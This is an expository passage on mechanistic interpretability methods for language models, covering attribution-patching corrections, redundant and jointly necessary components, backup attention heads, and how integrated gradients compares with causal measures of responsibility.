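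Correcting the estimates for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent across three tasks, compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the name task.

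Guided-AP can also use errors measured on past prompts to correct new estimates, because attribution patching tends to make similar errors on a given component each time. For factual completions in two Qwen models, adding each attention head's average past error to its estimates reduced the error in its average effect by 75 to 79 percent. On the name task, the same correction raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52 percent. The paper suggests selection bias as the reason, since the past measurements came from prompts where the head's estimate was large.

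The procedure checks the largest estimates first, both on the current prompt and when it collects past errors, so it may never measure a saturated component that has a large effect but a gradient near zero. A small shift shared with thousands of other components won't bring that component's estimate near the top. The average error can therefore fall a good deal while the largest errors remain.

### What a perfect estimate would miss

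Suppose a method removed all the remaining error. For the smooth OR at (1, 1), it would report zero for both inputs. To see where the redundancy goes, let t1 and t2 be the fractions of x1 and x2 that we remove. The output is then

F(t1, t2) = 1 − t1·t2

If we remove only x1, t2 stays at 0 and the output stays at 1 the whole way. The slope, the curvature and every higher derivative along that path are zero, so extra terms and extra steps can't change the answer. The redundancy appears only in the mixed second derivative:

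∂²F/∂t1∂t2 = −1

The mixed term measures how the slope for one input changes as we remove the other. Removing x1 does nothing while x2 is in place, but takes away the whole output once x2 is gone. The mixed term accounts for the entire effect of removing both.

Zhang and Wang leave mixed terms out of the correction because the effect of patching one component doesn't include them. The number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them for every pair would also grow with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs.

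An appendix, however, describes a shortcut that obtains every component's correction from one Hessian-vector product in which all the components change together. Taken literally, this shortcut would include the mixed terms. On the smooth OR, it would give each input a score of −1/2, and the two scores would add up to the joint effect of −1. These scores would estimate each input's separate effect less accurately but would reveal the redundancy.

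A variant of Guided-AP removes the mixed terms by averaging. It estimates each component's own curvature by changing all components at once, each randomly forwards or backwards, and multiplying the response by each component's direction. For the smooth OR, each trial gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average tends to 0. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* treats this variation as noise, which is correct when the target is the effect of one component alone.

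Even the mixed derivative can miss redundancy if it is computed at a single point. The capped sum is constant near (1, 1), so all its second derivatives there are zero. Only a change large enough to take the total below 1 reveals that either input can make up for the loss of the other.

### Why GIM has a larger error

In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, all except GPT-2's year task. This is not necessarily a failure, because GIM and the benchmark have different aims. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the GIM paper, describes the method as estimating what happens when several interacting components change together.

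Any method that aims to credit redundant components must do badly on them in this benchmark. For the smooth OR, giving each input half the credit produces an error of 1/2 for each, while the plain gradient gives neither input any credit and has no error.

But a large error is not evidence that GIM credits the right components, since random scores would also have a large error. GIM's estimates differ from the exact effect even where nothing is redundant. For example, both inputs are necessary in the product x·y at (1, 1). Removing x lowers the output by 1, which the plain gradient predicts exactly. GIM halves the gradient at certain products inside the network, and the same rule would predict a drop of only 1/2 here.

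Edin and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the temperature change works as intended. In Llama-3.2 1B, they selected heads in which several tokens had similar effects on the output. In these heads, the gradient with a higher temperature came closer than the plain gradient to the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together. But they concede that GIM assumes a patch always affects all the interacting scores, which may be false for some patches. A component that changes only one of the scores would then get credit for a joint effect it doesn't have.

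The two aims also produce different rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests sets of connections. Both papers report scores in six settings. GIM matched the five-step correction in one and beat it in the other five, such as by 3.54 to 2.15 on Gemma-2 2B's name task. Lower error on single components therefore doesn't guarantee a better set of connections. GIM's lead also doesn't show that redundant attention was the reason, since the temperature change contributed very little in Edin and colleagues' word-replacement tests.

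## Finding redundant causes by changing the reference run or removing sets

Even a perfect estimate of the single-component effect gives each of two redundant inputs a score of zero. To find them, a researcher has to measure effects outside the intact clean run, for example by starting from the corrupted run or by removing some components before testing the rest.

### Slopes in the clean and corrupted runs

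For the capped sum, both slopes are 0 at (1, 1), where each input is already enough. At (0, 0) both slopes are 1, because adding either input raises the output. The reverse is true of the AND function, which needs both inputs:

max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Both of its slopes are 1 at (1, 1), the clean run in this table, because reducing either input lowers the output. Both are 0 at (0, 0), the corrupted run, because raising one input alone doesn't change the output.

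| Function | Noising: slope for x1 | Exact effect of removing x1 | Denoising: slope for x1 | Exact effect of adding x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND function | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

The slopes predict every exact effect correctly, so a better approximation wouldn't help. Noising misses redundant causes, and denoising misses causes that are sufficient only together. Denoising fails on the AND function for the same reason that noising fails on the capped sum. At (0, 0), the absence of either input is enough to keep the AND function at 0, so that output is overdetermined.

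Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of AND in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head without "Peace" has no effect.

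Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 for both the capped sum and the AND function. It therefore credits redundant causes but doesn't distinguish them from jointly necessary ones, whereas comparing the two endpoints does.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals an interaction term, if both effects count as positive when the component helps. The term measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. It is −1 for the capped sum, +1 for the AND function and 0 for the plain sum.

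They then ranked attention heads by exact patching in each direction. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the name task, where the corrupted prompt used different names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Neither ranking was complete. Noising gave low scores to backup heads, whose interactions were negative. Denoising gave scores near zero to heads that detect a repeated name, which matter only if other heads are active.

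### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues base a theory of circuits on this asymmetry. They sort connections by how a receiving component, B, responds to the components that feed into it, A1, A2 and so on.

- In an AND gate, B = A1 ∧ A2 ∧ …, so B is active only if all the senders are.
- In an OR gate, B = A1 ∨ A2 ∨ …, so one active sender is enough.
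- In an ADDER gate, B = A1 + A2 + …, so each sender contributes independently.

For a receiver that connects directly to the output, noising and denoising both recover ADDER gates in full, but only noising recovers a complete AND gate and only denoising recovers a complete OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that this happens because noising starts with every gate at 1 and switches senders off, while denoising starts with every gate at 0 and switches them on.

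Researchers usually look for faithful circuits, but a circuit can also be complete, meaning that removing it destroys the behaviour. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.) The smallest fully faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER connections but only one connection from each OR gate, whereas the smallest complete circuit contains all the OR and ADDER connections but only one from each AND gate. A method can therefore score very well on faithfulness while missing most of the redundant causes, and a preference for small circuits makes this more likely.

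The number of OR-gate inputs a noising method finds depends on what it does after each test. A greedy search that tests A1 first finds no change and removes A1 permanently. When it then tests A2, nothing else is keeping B active, so removing A2 has an effect and A2 stays in the circuit. Testing in the opposite order keeps A1 instead. Gradient methods compute each slope with all the other components in place, so they find neither.

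Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 and feed into 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With noising, greedy search found one head and EAP found neither. With denoising, both methods found both. EAP's result is less clear-cut in a trained network, where slopes are rarely exactly zero.

To fix this, they run the same method in both directions. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. To build a single circuit with EAP, they add the two gradient estimates together. For the toy functions, the sum gives each AND or OR connection a score of 1 and each ADDER connection a score of 2, exactly twice the scores from integrated gradients. The sum therefore brings redundant causes into the circuit, but identifying which ones are redundant requires comparing the two estimates.

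They tried this on GPT-2 small with EAP, greedy search and a method that learns which connections to keep. For circuits of the same size, removing the combined circuit hurt performance more than removing the noising circuit did, and the gap was widest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds, as expected if noising keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate. Faithfulness hardly changed except with EAP, where the combined circuit did much better. In the name task, OR gates nearly always connected heads with the same function, while AND gates typically connected heads with different functions.

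### Limits of the gate description

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, but their definitions don't guarantee it. Adding an input to such a combination can never lower its output. Representing every logical function also requires NOT, which *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) includes when it builds all such functions from simple model neurons. A network can compute NOT for inputs of 0 and 1 as ReLU(1 − x), as *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) shows.

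This omission matters for preemption. In the bottle model, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does *not* hit. A backup head that stays inactive while the main head is active has the same structure, as does a component that suppresses another's output.

Real components also have graded responses, so their gate type can depend on how large an effect must be to count. Suppose B is the sigmoid of 6·A1 + 6·A2 − 4. B is 0.02 with both senders off, 0.88 with one on and almost 1 with both on. Adding one sender to the corrupted run raises B by 0.86, while removing one from the clean run lowers it by 0.12. B is therefore an OR gate if we count only effects above 0.2, but an ADDER gate if we count all effects above 0.1.

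The language-model results depend on similar choices. If the noising circuit contains many more connections than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two circuits the same size. This kept their measure of misclassification acceptably low, but the theory doesn't require the sizes to match. Greedy search yielded nearly equal numbers of all three types, while EAP yielded far fewer OR connections, so we can't infer from these counts how common redundancy is in GPT-2.

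*CLUE* (2025), a method for making language models forget selected information, simplifies the scheme to suit its purpose. It treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit for the unwanted information and as AND gates in the circuit for what the model should retain. The labels are best read as descriptions of how components behave between two particular prompts, under a particular threshold.

### Removing a known set first

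Denoising finds redundant causes that are active in the clean run. It can miss a backup that is idle there, because copying the backup's clean output into the corrupted run changes very little. In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit, so copying that fact into a world without any throws does not break the bottle. Finding such a backup requires a run in which it is active, whether or not it counts as a cause of the original answer.

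Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, create such a run by removing the main components. They test this on the name task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output. Earlier work had found eight backup heads that partly take over when these three are missing. The correct name normally leads the other name by 2.57 points. Removing the three name movers lowers this lead by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

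The method, CoAx, measures each remaining head's effect before and after removing a known set S. Write z for the model's scores for every possible next token, with a subscript for whatever the researcher has removed. The two effects of head u are

δ(u) = z − z₍ᵤ₎

δ(u | S) = z₍S₎ − z₍S, u₎

and the CoAx score is the growth in their size:

E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

Here E is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that is the same for every token does not contribute to E, since it would not affect the model's predictions.

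When the known set S contains only x1, removing it from the capped sum raises the effect of x2 from 0 to 1. The same removal lowers the effect of x2 from 1 to 0 in the AND function and leaves it at 1 in the plain sum. Gong and colleagues prove that the change from δ(u) to δ(u | S) equals the sum of the interactions between u and the members of S, including those involving three or more components. For the smooth OR, this change reflects the same redundancy that appeared in the mixed second derivative.

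They also prove that scores from the intact model cannot always identify a backup. Let q be 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are absent, let b be the backup's activation, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)·b

The output is the smooth OR of q and b. Suppose there is also a component n that the output ignores, and that b and n both have an activation of 1. When q is 1, the output has zero slope with respect to both b and n, and removing either one changes nothing. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, its slope and the effect of removing it alone therefore gives b and n the same value. When q is 0, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still changes nothing.

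The proof does not rule out other kinds of score. The mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −1 even in the intact model, while the one with respect to q and n is 0. Integrated gradients also distinguishes b from n if every component has a baseline of 0, because it then assigns 1/2 to b and 0 to n.

### How well this recovers the backup heads

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backup heads fell in the ranking. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

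| Measure of each head's effect | Intact model | After removing the name movers | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 | not tested | not tested |

In the intact model, exact removal did slightly worse than either version of attribution patching, so errors in the gradient estimates don't explain why these methods missed the backups. The same gradients nearly match exact removal when compared across two states of the network. GradDrop, which cuts gradient paths one layer at a time, helps a little in each column, but much less than comparing the two states does.

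The version of EAP-IG tested here moved the heads of one layer at a time, so name movers in other layers remained active and could still make a backup look unnecessary. Hanna and colleagues' original version might have done better because it changes the whole prompt, which weakens both the name movers and the backup.

The AUC of 0.941 also makes the ranking look more precise than it is. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20, though the intact AtP* ranking had none in its top eight. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

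The test is partly circular, because the researchers who first identified the backups also found them by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second list of five likely backups using only attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were on the original list. CoAx had an AUC of 0.983 for the second list, compared with 0.444 for exact removal in the intact model.

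They also checked that the heads CoAx selects carry the compensation. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their original outputs to prevent them from responding. This lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

A simpler measure, which ranked heads by how strongly their activity correlated with that of the name movers, came close with an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. But removing the heads it selected reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less accurately. The resulting lead was off by an average of 1.79 points per prompt, compared with 0.99 for CoAx. Random heads were off by only 1.24, so CoAx's advantage on this test was modest.

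The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues used CoAx to find heads that support the copying of repeated sequences in eight models. Removing these heads along with the main ones always did more damage than removing the main ones along with random heads, by a factor of 6.7 on average. The average factor was 6.9 for heads chosen by ordinary AtP* in the intact model, so comparing two states gave no overall advantage in this test. In another test, CoAx scores agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

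### The cost of searching for sets

CoAx requires the user to supply the main components. Supplying one name mover is enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowers it to 0.74. Random sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output gave about 0.40, which is worse than chance. The score is therefore specific to the set supplied, and the wrong set makes it misleading.

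Without a starting set, a researcher would have to search through combinations of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about nine quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that smaller tests can't replace this search in general, because the joint effect of a set is the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Eleven heads have 2,036 such terms.

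Larger sets aren't always more informative either. In the same model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowered the correct name's lead by less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

CoAx measures only the total of the interactions, so it doesn't have to separate them. For the name task it takes 283 forward passes, not counting the original run. Testing each head with each name mover separately takes 567 forward passes and gives a slightly lower AUC, 0.927, because it omits interactions among three or more heads. Comparing plain attribution patching in the two states takes only two forward and two backward passes but, unlike CoAx, requires a metric for the task, such as the lead of one name over the other.

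With true overdetermination, noising can't identify the set of redundant causes, but denoising could, since it finds both inputs of the capped sum. Removing one input would then show that the other had become necessary.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that removing a component can make a model appear to repair itself. If later components stop counteracting the missing signal, as the late MLP layers did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the output recovers somewhat even if no backup has switched on.

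They tested this on models judging whether statements were true or false. In each of four models, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal gradually. A dose λ of 1 is the original signal, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

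E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 at the original dose of 1, −0.33 at 0 and +0.40 at −1. At a dose of 0 it still works against the right answer, although the improvement of 0.73 from the original dose looks like repair.

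Ordinary ablation doesn't let the researcher choose the dose. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 3, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −3, well past the false statement's value. Zeroing a neuron, the most common way to remove its signal, can therefore reverse and exaggerate that signal instead.

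Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten later heads from GPT-2 small's name circuit. Seven of them, including five known backups, followed a straight line with a negative slope. They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active.

Their argument against a sudden switch has independent support. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output in quarter steps, the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase was nearly linear, with no threshold at which the backups switched on.

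But a negative slope means only that a component's contribution increases as the core's signal weakens. Redundant causes also behave this way, so the slope is not evidence of opposition. In the smooth OR, the effect of removing x2 is 1 − x1, which falls linearly as x1 grows, even though x2 never lowers the output. To distinguish redundancy from opposition, we need the sign of the component's contribution in the intact model.

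For the name task, that sign supports both explanations. The eight backups together added 0.57 to the correct name's lead before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards, so as a group they were already increasing the lead. The contribution of the other 133 heads changed even more, from −0.77 to +0.39, and at least part of that change came from heads reducing the lead less than before. The steepest slope that Ahmad and colleagues found, −0.89, belonged to a head already known for suppressing the name the model is about to predict, while the steepest slope for a backup was −0.13.

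The objection affects some measures more than others. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution repeatedly selected that suppressing head. CoAx is less vulnerable because it tracks the size of each head's effect, so a suppressor that only weakens gets a negative score.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the straight line is limited. The doses they held back for testing lay between those they had fitted, and a slightly curved line predicted them better. Most of the work was also on a single task.

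In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of compensation separately. They removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 points of the loss. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 points by suppressing less, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the rest. Reduced suppression therefore explains at least a third of the compensation, and possibly more, because the 0.51 may include reduced suppression by components that nobody had identified as suppressors.

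Compensation also occurred without deletion. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten such heads at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Compensation depended heavily on model size. When the heads' direct contribution fell by 0.5 points, Pythia-410M recovered all of the loss, while Pythia-12B recovered only about a quarter. Results from GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied backups most closely, may therefore overstate how much larger models compensate on the same task.

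## Whether the restored credit goes to actual causes

Removing sets of components shows which ones could have produced an output, but not which ones did. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT may likewise restore credit to redundant inputs that could have produced the output but didn't. One way to check this is to compare the restored credit with a measure from causal theory that grades causes instead of only listing them.

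### Degree of responsibility

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, yet under Halpern and Pearl's original definition each of the 11 is a cause of the victory. Each of the winner's votes is also a cause if the result is 6–5, when every one of them was decisive. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to separate these cases, so they defined the degree of responsibility of a cause as

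1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the effect depends on the candidate cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

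Chockler and Halpern based their measure on the 2001 definition of cause, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) extended it to the 2005 version. Under the 2015 version, redundant events form one joint cause, so Elimelech and colleagues redefine the measure as 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of variables that must change together. For the 11–0 election this is again 1/6, because six votes would have to change.

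If n causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect depends on any one of them only once the other n − 1 are removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/n. Integrated gradients (IG) also gives 1/n to each of n sufficient inputs in a capped sum. For equal, sufficient causes, the restored credit therefore matches a recognised measure of causation.

### Where the two measures differ

IG's scores match the degree of responsibility only when one input is enough to produce the full output. Suppose m inputs are all at 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as their total goes from q − 1 to q, so the full output takes q inputs. IG gives each input 1/m whatever q is, because the scores must be equal and add up to 1. Each input's degree of responsibility is 1/(m − q + 1), which equals 1/m only when q = 1.

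| Case | Inputs at 1 | Inputs required | Responsibility of each | IG for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND function | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 election | 11 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 election | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |

In the AND function each input is a but-for cause, so all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count it as a full cause. IG can't give each a score of 1, because the output rose by only 1 and completeness requires the scores to add up to that rise. Causation has no fixed total to divide among the causes, so the responsibilities add up to 1 for the capped sum, 2 for the AND function and 6 for the 6–5 election.

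Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If three components each have a responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two. A researcher can't infer this from IG scores alone. Three inputs with IG scores of 1/3 might be equally redundant, or they might all be necessary, so that losing any one removes the output.

The measures also differ when causes have unequal strengths. In min(1, 3·x1 + x2) at (1, 1), either input is enough, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, while IG gives them 3/4 and 1/4. An example from Halpern shows how much the two measures can differ. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Let T be the number of kilograms needed to kill the fish, and suppose a network computes min(1, total/T). From a baseline of no pollution, IG gives the companies 5/8 and 3/8 for every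 T up to 160.

| Amount that kills the fish | Responsibility, 100 kg company | Responsibility, 60 kg company | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 | 5/8, 3/8 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 or 1/2 | 5/8, 3/8 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8, 3/8 |

With a threshold of 120 kilograms, both companies were necessary, and with a threshold of 50, either was enough. IG gives the same scores in both cases because it measures only how much each company put in.

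With a threshold of 80 kilograms, the larger company's pollution was enough by itself and the smaller company's was not. Under the 2001 definition, the smaller company is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, in which case the smaller company's 60 would have decided the outcome. The 2015 definition holds other variables fixed only at their actual values, so only the larger company is a cause under it. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right, and notes that the law would typically hold the smaller company partly responsible. Neurons take intermediate values all the time, so the 2001 definition could count a great many of them as causes.

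Averaging over prompts can hide these differences. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But each has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, which is the responsibility he should expect to have, given what he knows. Similarly, if ten attention heads each produce the answer alone on a different tenth of the prompts, each has an average score of 1/10. Ten heads that are each sufficient on their own on every prompt can have the same average, even though only the second model has redundancy, and a great deal of it.

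*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) compares plain gradients with known actual causes in reinforcement-learning environments. It counts a variable as a cause if its gradient is above a cutoff, which is chosen using the known causes. The method worked well with one cause but less well as the number of causes grew. The paper attributes this to using one cutoff for causes that behave differently, so the result is not direct evidence about redundancy.

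### One function with different causes

Even a perfect way of dividing credit would have trouble with preemption, where one cause prevents another from having an effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives the example of a bank that checks an applicant's credit history only if the applicant is male and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has a bad credit history, is rejected. The cause is her gender, since the bank never checked her credit history. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit history.

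Another bank might check credit first and ask about gender only if the credit is good. Both banks lend to the same people, but this one turns Alice down because of her credit. A method based only on who gets a loan can't give the right answer for both banks.

The smooth OR, x1 + x2 − x1·x2, has the same problem. The two networks below compute it, each with one internal term, g.

Network A: g = x2·(1 − x1), output = x1 + g

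Network B: g = x1·(1 − x2), output = x2 + g

Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and the effect is an output of at least 1. When both inputs are 1 in network A, x1 shuts off the route from x2, so g is 0. If we hold g at 0 and set x1 to 0, the output falls to 0, so x1 is a cause under the 2015 definition. Setting x2 to 0 never changes the output, because x2 affects it only through g, which is 0 either way. In network B the roles are reversed, and x2 is the only cause. Halpern analyses the same structure as a forest fire, with one variable for lightning and another for "a match but no lightning". Only the lightning is then a cause under all three versions of the definition.

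This gives an argument against any attribution method with implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function get the same scores.

1. Networks A and B compute the same function.
2. When both inputs are 1, only x1 causes the output in network A, and only x2 does in network B.
3. An implementation-invariant method gives x1 the same score in both networks, and likewise x2.
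4. A method that tracks actual causes must score a cause higher than a non-cause.

An attribution method that tracked the causes would have to score x1 higher than x2 in network A and lower in network B, but premise 3 makes that impossible. IG gives both inputs 1/2 in both networks.

The argument also holds without multiplication. A network can compute the maximum of two inputs as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) or as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose the inputs are (1, 0.99) and the effect is an output of at least 0.9. In the first network, the ReLU outputs 0, so x1 is the only cause. In the second, x1 adds only 0.01 through the ReLU, so x2 is the only cause. IG gives x1 all the credit in both networks, which is correct only for the first.

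### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is simple algebra. It leaves open whether trained networks contain such gates, although attention and gated layers do multiply activations together.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which requires us to treat g as a variable. If we include only the inputs and the output, A and B become the same causal model, and the pair of inputs is a joint cause in both under the 2015 definition. We have less choice about variables in a network than in a forest fire, because g is a number that the network computes. Mueller calls neural networks complete causal graphs, meaning that they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. Leaving out g would discard part of that explanation.

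But there is a third way to compute the function, which makes the premise less comfortable.

Network C: p = x1·x2, output = x1 + x2 − p

When both inputs are 1, p is also 1. If we hold p at 1 and set either input to 0, the output falls to 0.

| Network | Internal term when both inputs are 1 | Causes under the 2015 definition | IG for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g = 0 | x1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| B | g = 0 | x2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
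| C | p = 1 | x1 and x2, each separately | 1/2, 1/2 |

One could reasonably blame the definition for this instead of the attribution method. A compiler might rearrange the formula while optimising a program, and it would be strange if that changed what caused the answer. The verdicts seem most useful when the internal term is a component with its own function, such as an attention head, and least useful when it is only a step in the arithmetic. The order in which a bank makes its checks is clearly one of the useful cases.

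A further objection is that the test uses impossible states. In network A, g would naturally be 1 if x1 were 0 and x2 were 1, but the test holds g at 0. Chockler and Halpern raise this objection about the broken bottle example, where the test assumes that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. If we rule out such states, Suzy's throw is still a cause under the 2001 definition, because we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw. Her responsibility drops from 1 to 1/2 and Billy's stays at 0. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that supposition, so it would name the two throws as a joint cause. The second premise therefore survives this objection under the 2001 definition but not the 2015 one.

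*What caused what?* (2017) develops a rival account of actual causation for systems such as neural networks and logic gates. It represents time explicitly, so Billy's rock arrives either after Suzy's or at the same moment, and in the second case the example becomes ordinary overdetermination. That case differs from network A, where the inputs also arrive together but the wiring makes them asymmetric, since x1 can shut off x2 but not the reverse.

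The third premise follows from the definition of implementation invariance, but we can ask why a method should have that property. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning blame or credit for the output to the inputs, and that this description doesn't mention implementation details. Alice's case is a counterexample, because we can't tell what to blame without knowing how the bank reached its decision. The property makes more sense if the question is about the function, such as which inputs would have to change to get a different output.

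Defenders of attribution might reject the fourth premise because their scores were never meant to identify the causes of one event, but that reply accepts the conclusion. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, similarly describe Shapley values as measuring marginal contributions instead of identifying singular causes.

Giving up implementation invariance does not by itself solve the problem. DeepLIFT's scores depend on the implementation, but its RevealCancel rule still gives half the credit to an input whose route is shut off. At (1, 0.99), its Rescale rule gives x1 all the credit in both versions of the maximum, just as IG does.

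### Scoring internal connections

A better reply is to score the network's internal parts instead of its inputs. Implementation invariance then doesn't constrain the scores, because networks A, B and C have different internal parts. Suppose we score each connection into the output with edge attribution patching, using a baseline of zero. In network A, the connection from x1 scores 1 and the one from g scores 0. In network B, the connection from x2 scores 1 and the one from g scores 0. In network C, the direct connection from each input scores 1 and the one from p scores −1.

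These scores match the causal verdicts on the inputs in all three networks because changing a single connection leaves all other routes at their actual values, which is one of the tests the 2015 definition allows.

Halpern gives an example in which one variable switches on two others, either of which is enough for the effect. The first variable is a but-for cause, since without it neither of the others would be on. But if we change it along only one path and freeze the other, the effect still occurs. In the same way, an early attention head that feeds two redundant later heads would appear unimportant along each path, although removing it would stop the model from producing the answer. A researcher therefore has to measure a component's total effect as well as its effect through each connection.

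Tracing causes back from internal components to the inputs is also risky, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a token can activate a head that produces the answer without the answer depending on the token. Mueller expects transitivity to fail by default in neural networks, because there are usually many routes around any one neuron.

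Conversely, a component can explain how an internal feature arises without much affecting the output. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps it continue numbered lists, but their circuit had no connections leading into that feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature as the target, he found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number sequences to detectors of increasing sequences.

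### Dormant backups

Gong and colleagues model a backup with the function q + (1 − q)·b, which is network A with q (the main heads) in place of x1 and b (the backup) in place of x2. While the main heads are working, the term (1 − q)·b is 0, so the main heads, not the backup, cause the output, just as Suzy's throw, not Billy's, breaks the bottle.

With a baseline of 0, IG gives the backup half credit. That credit comes entirely from points on the path where the main heads are partly switched off, and the model was in none of those states when it produced the answer.

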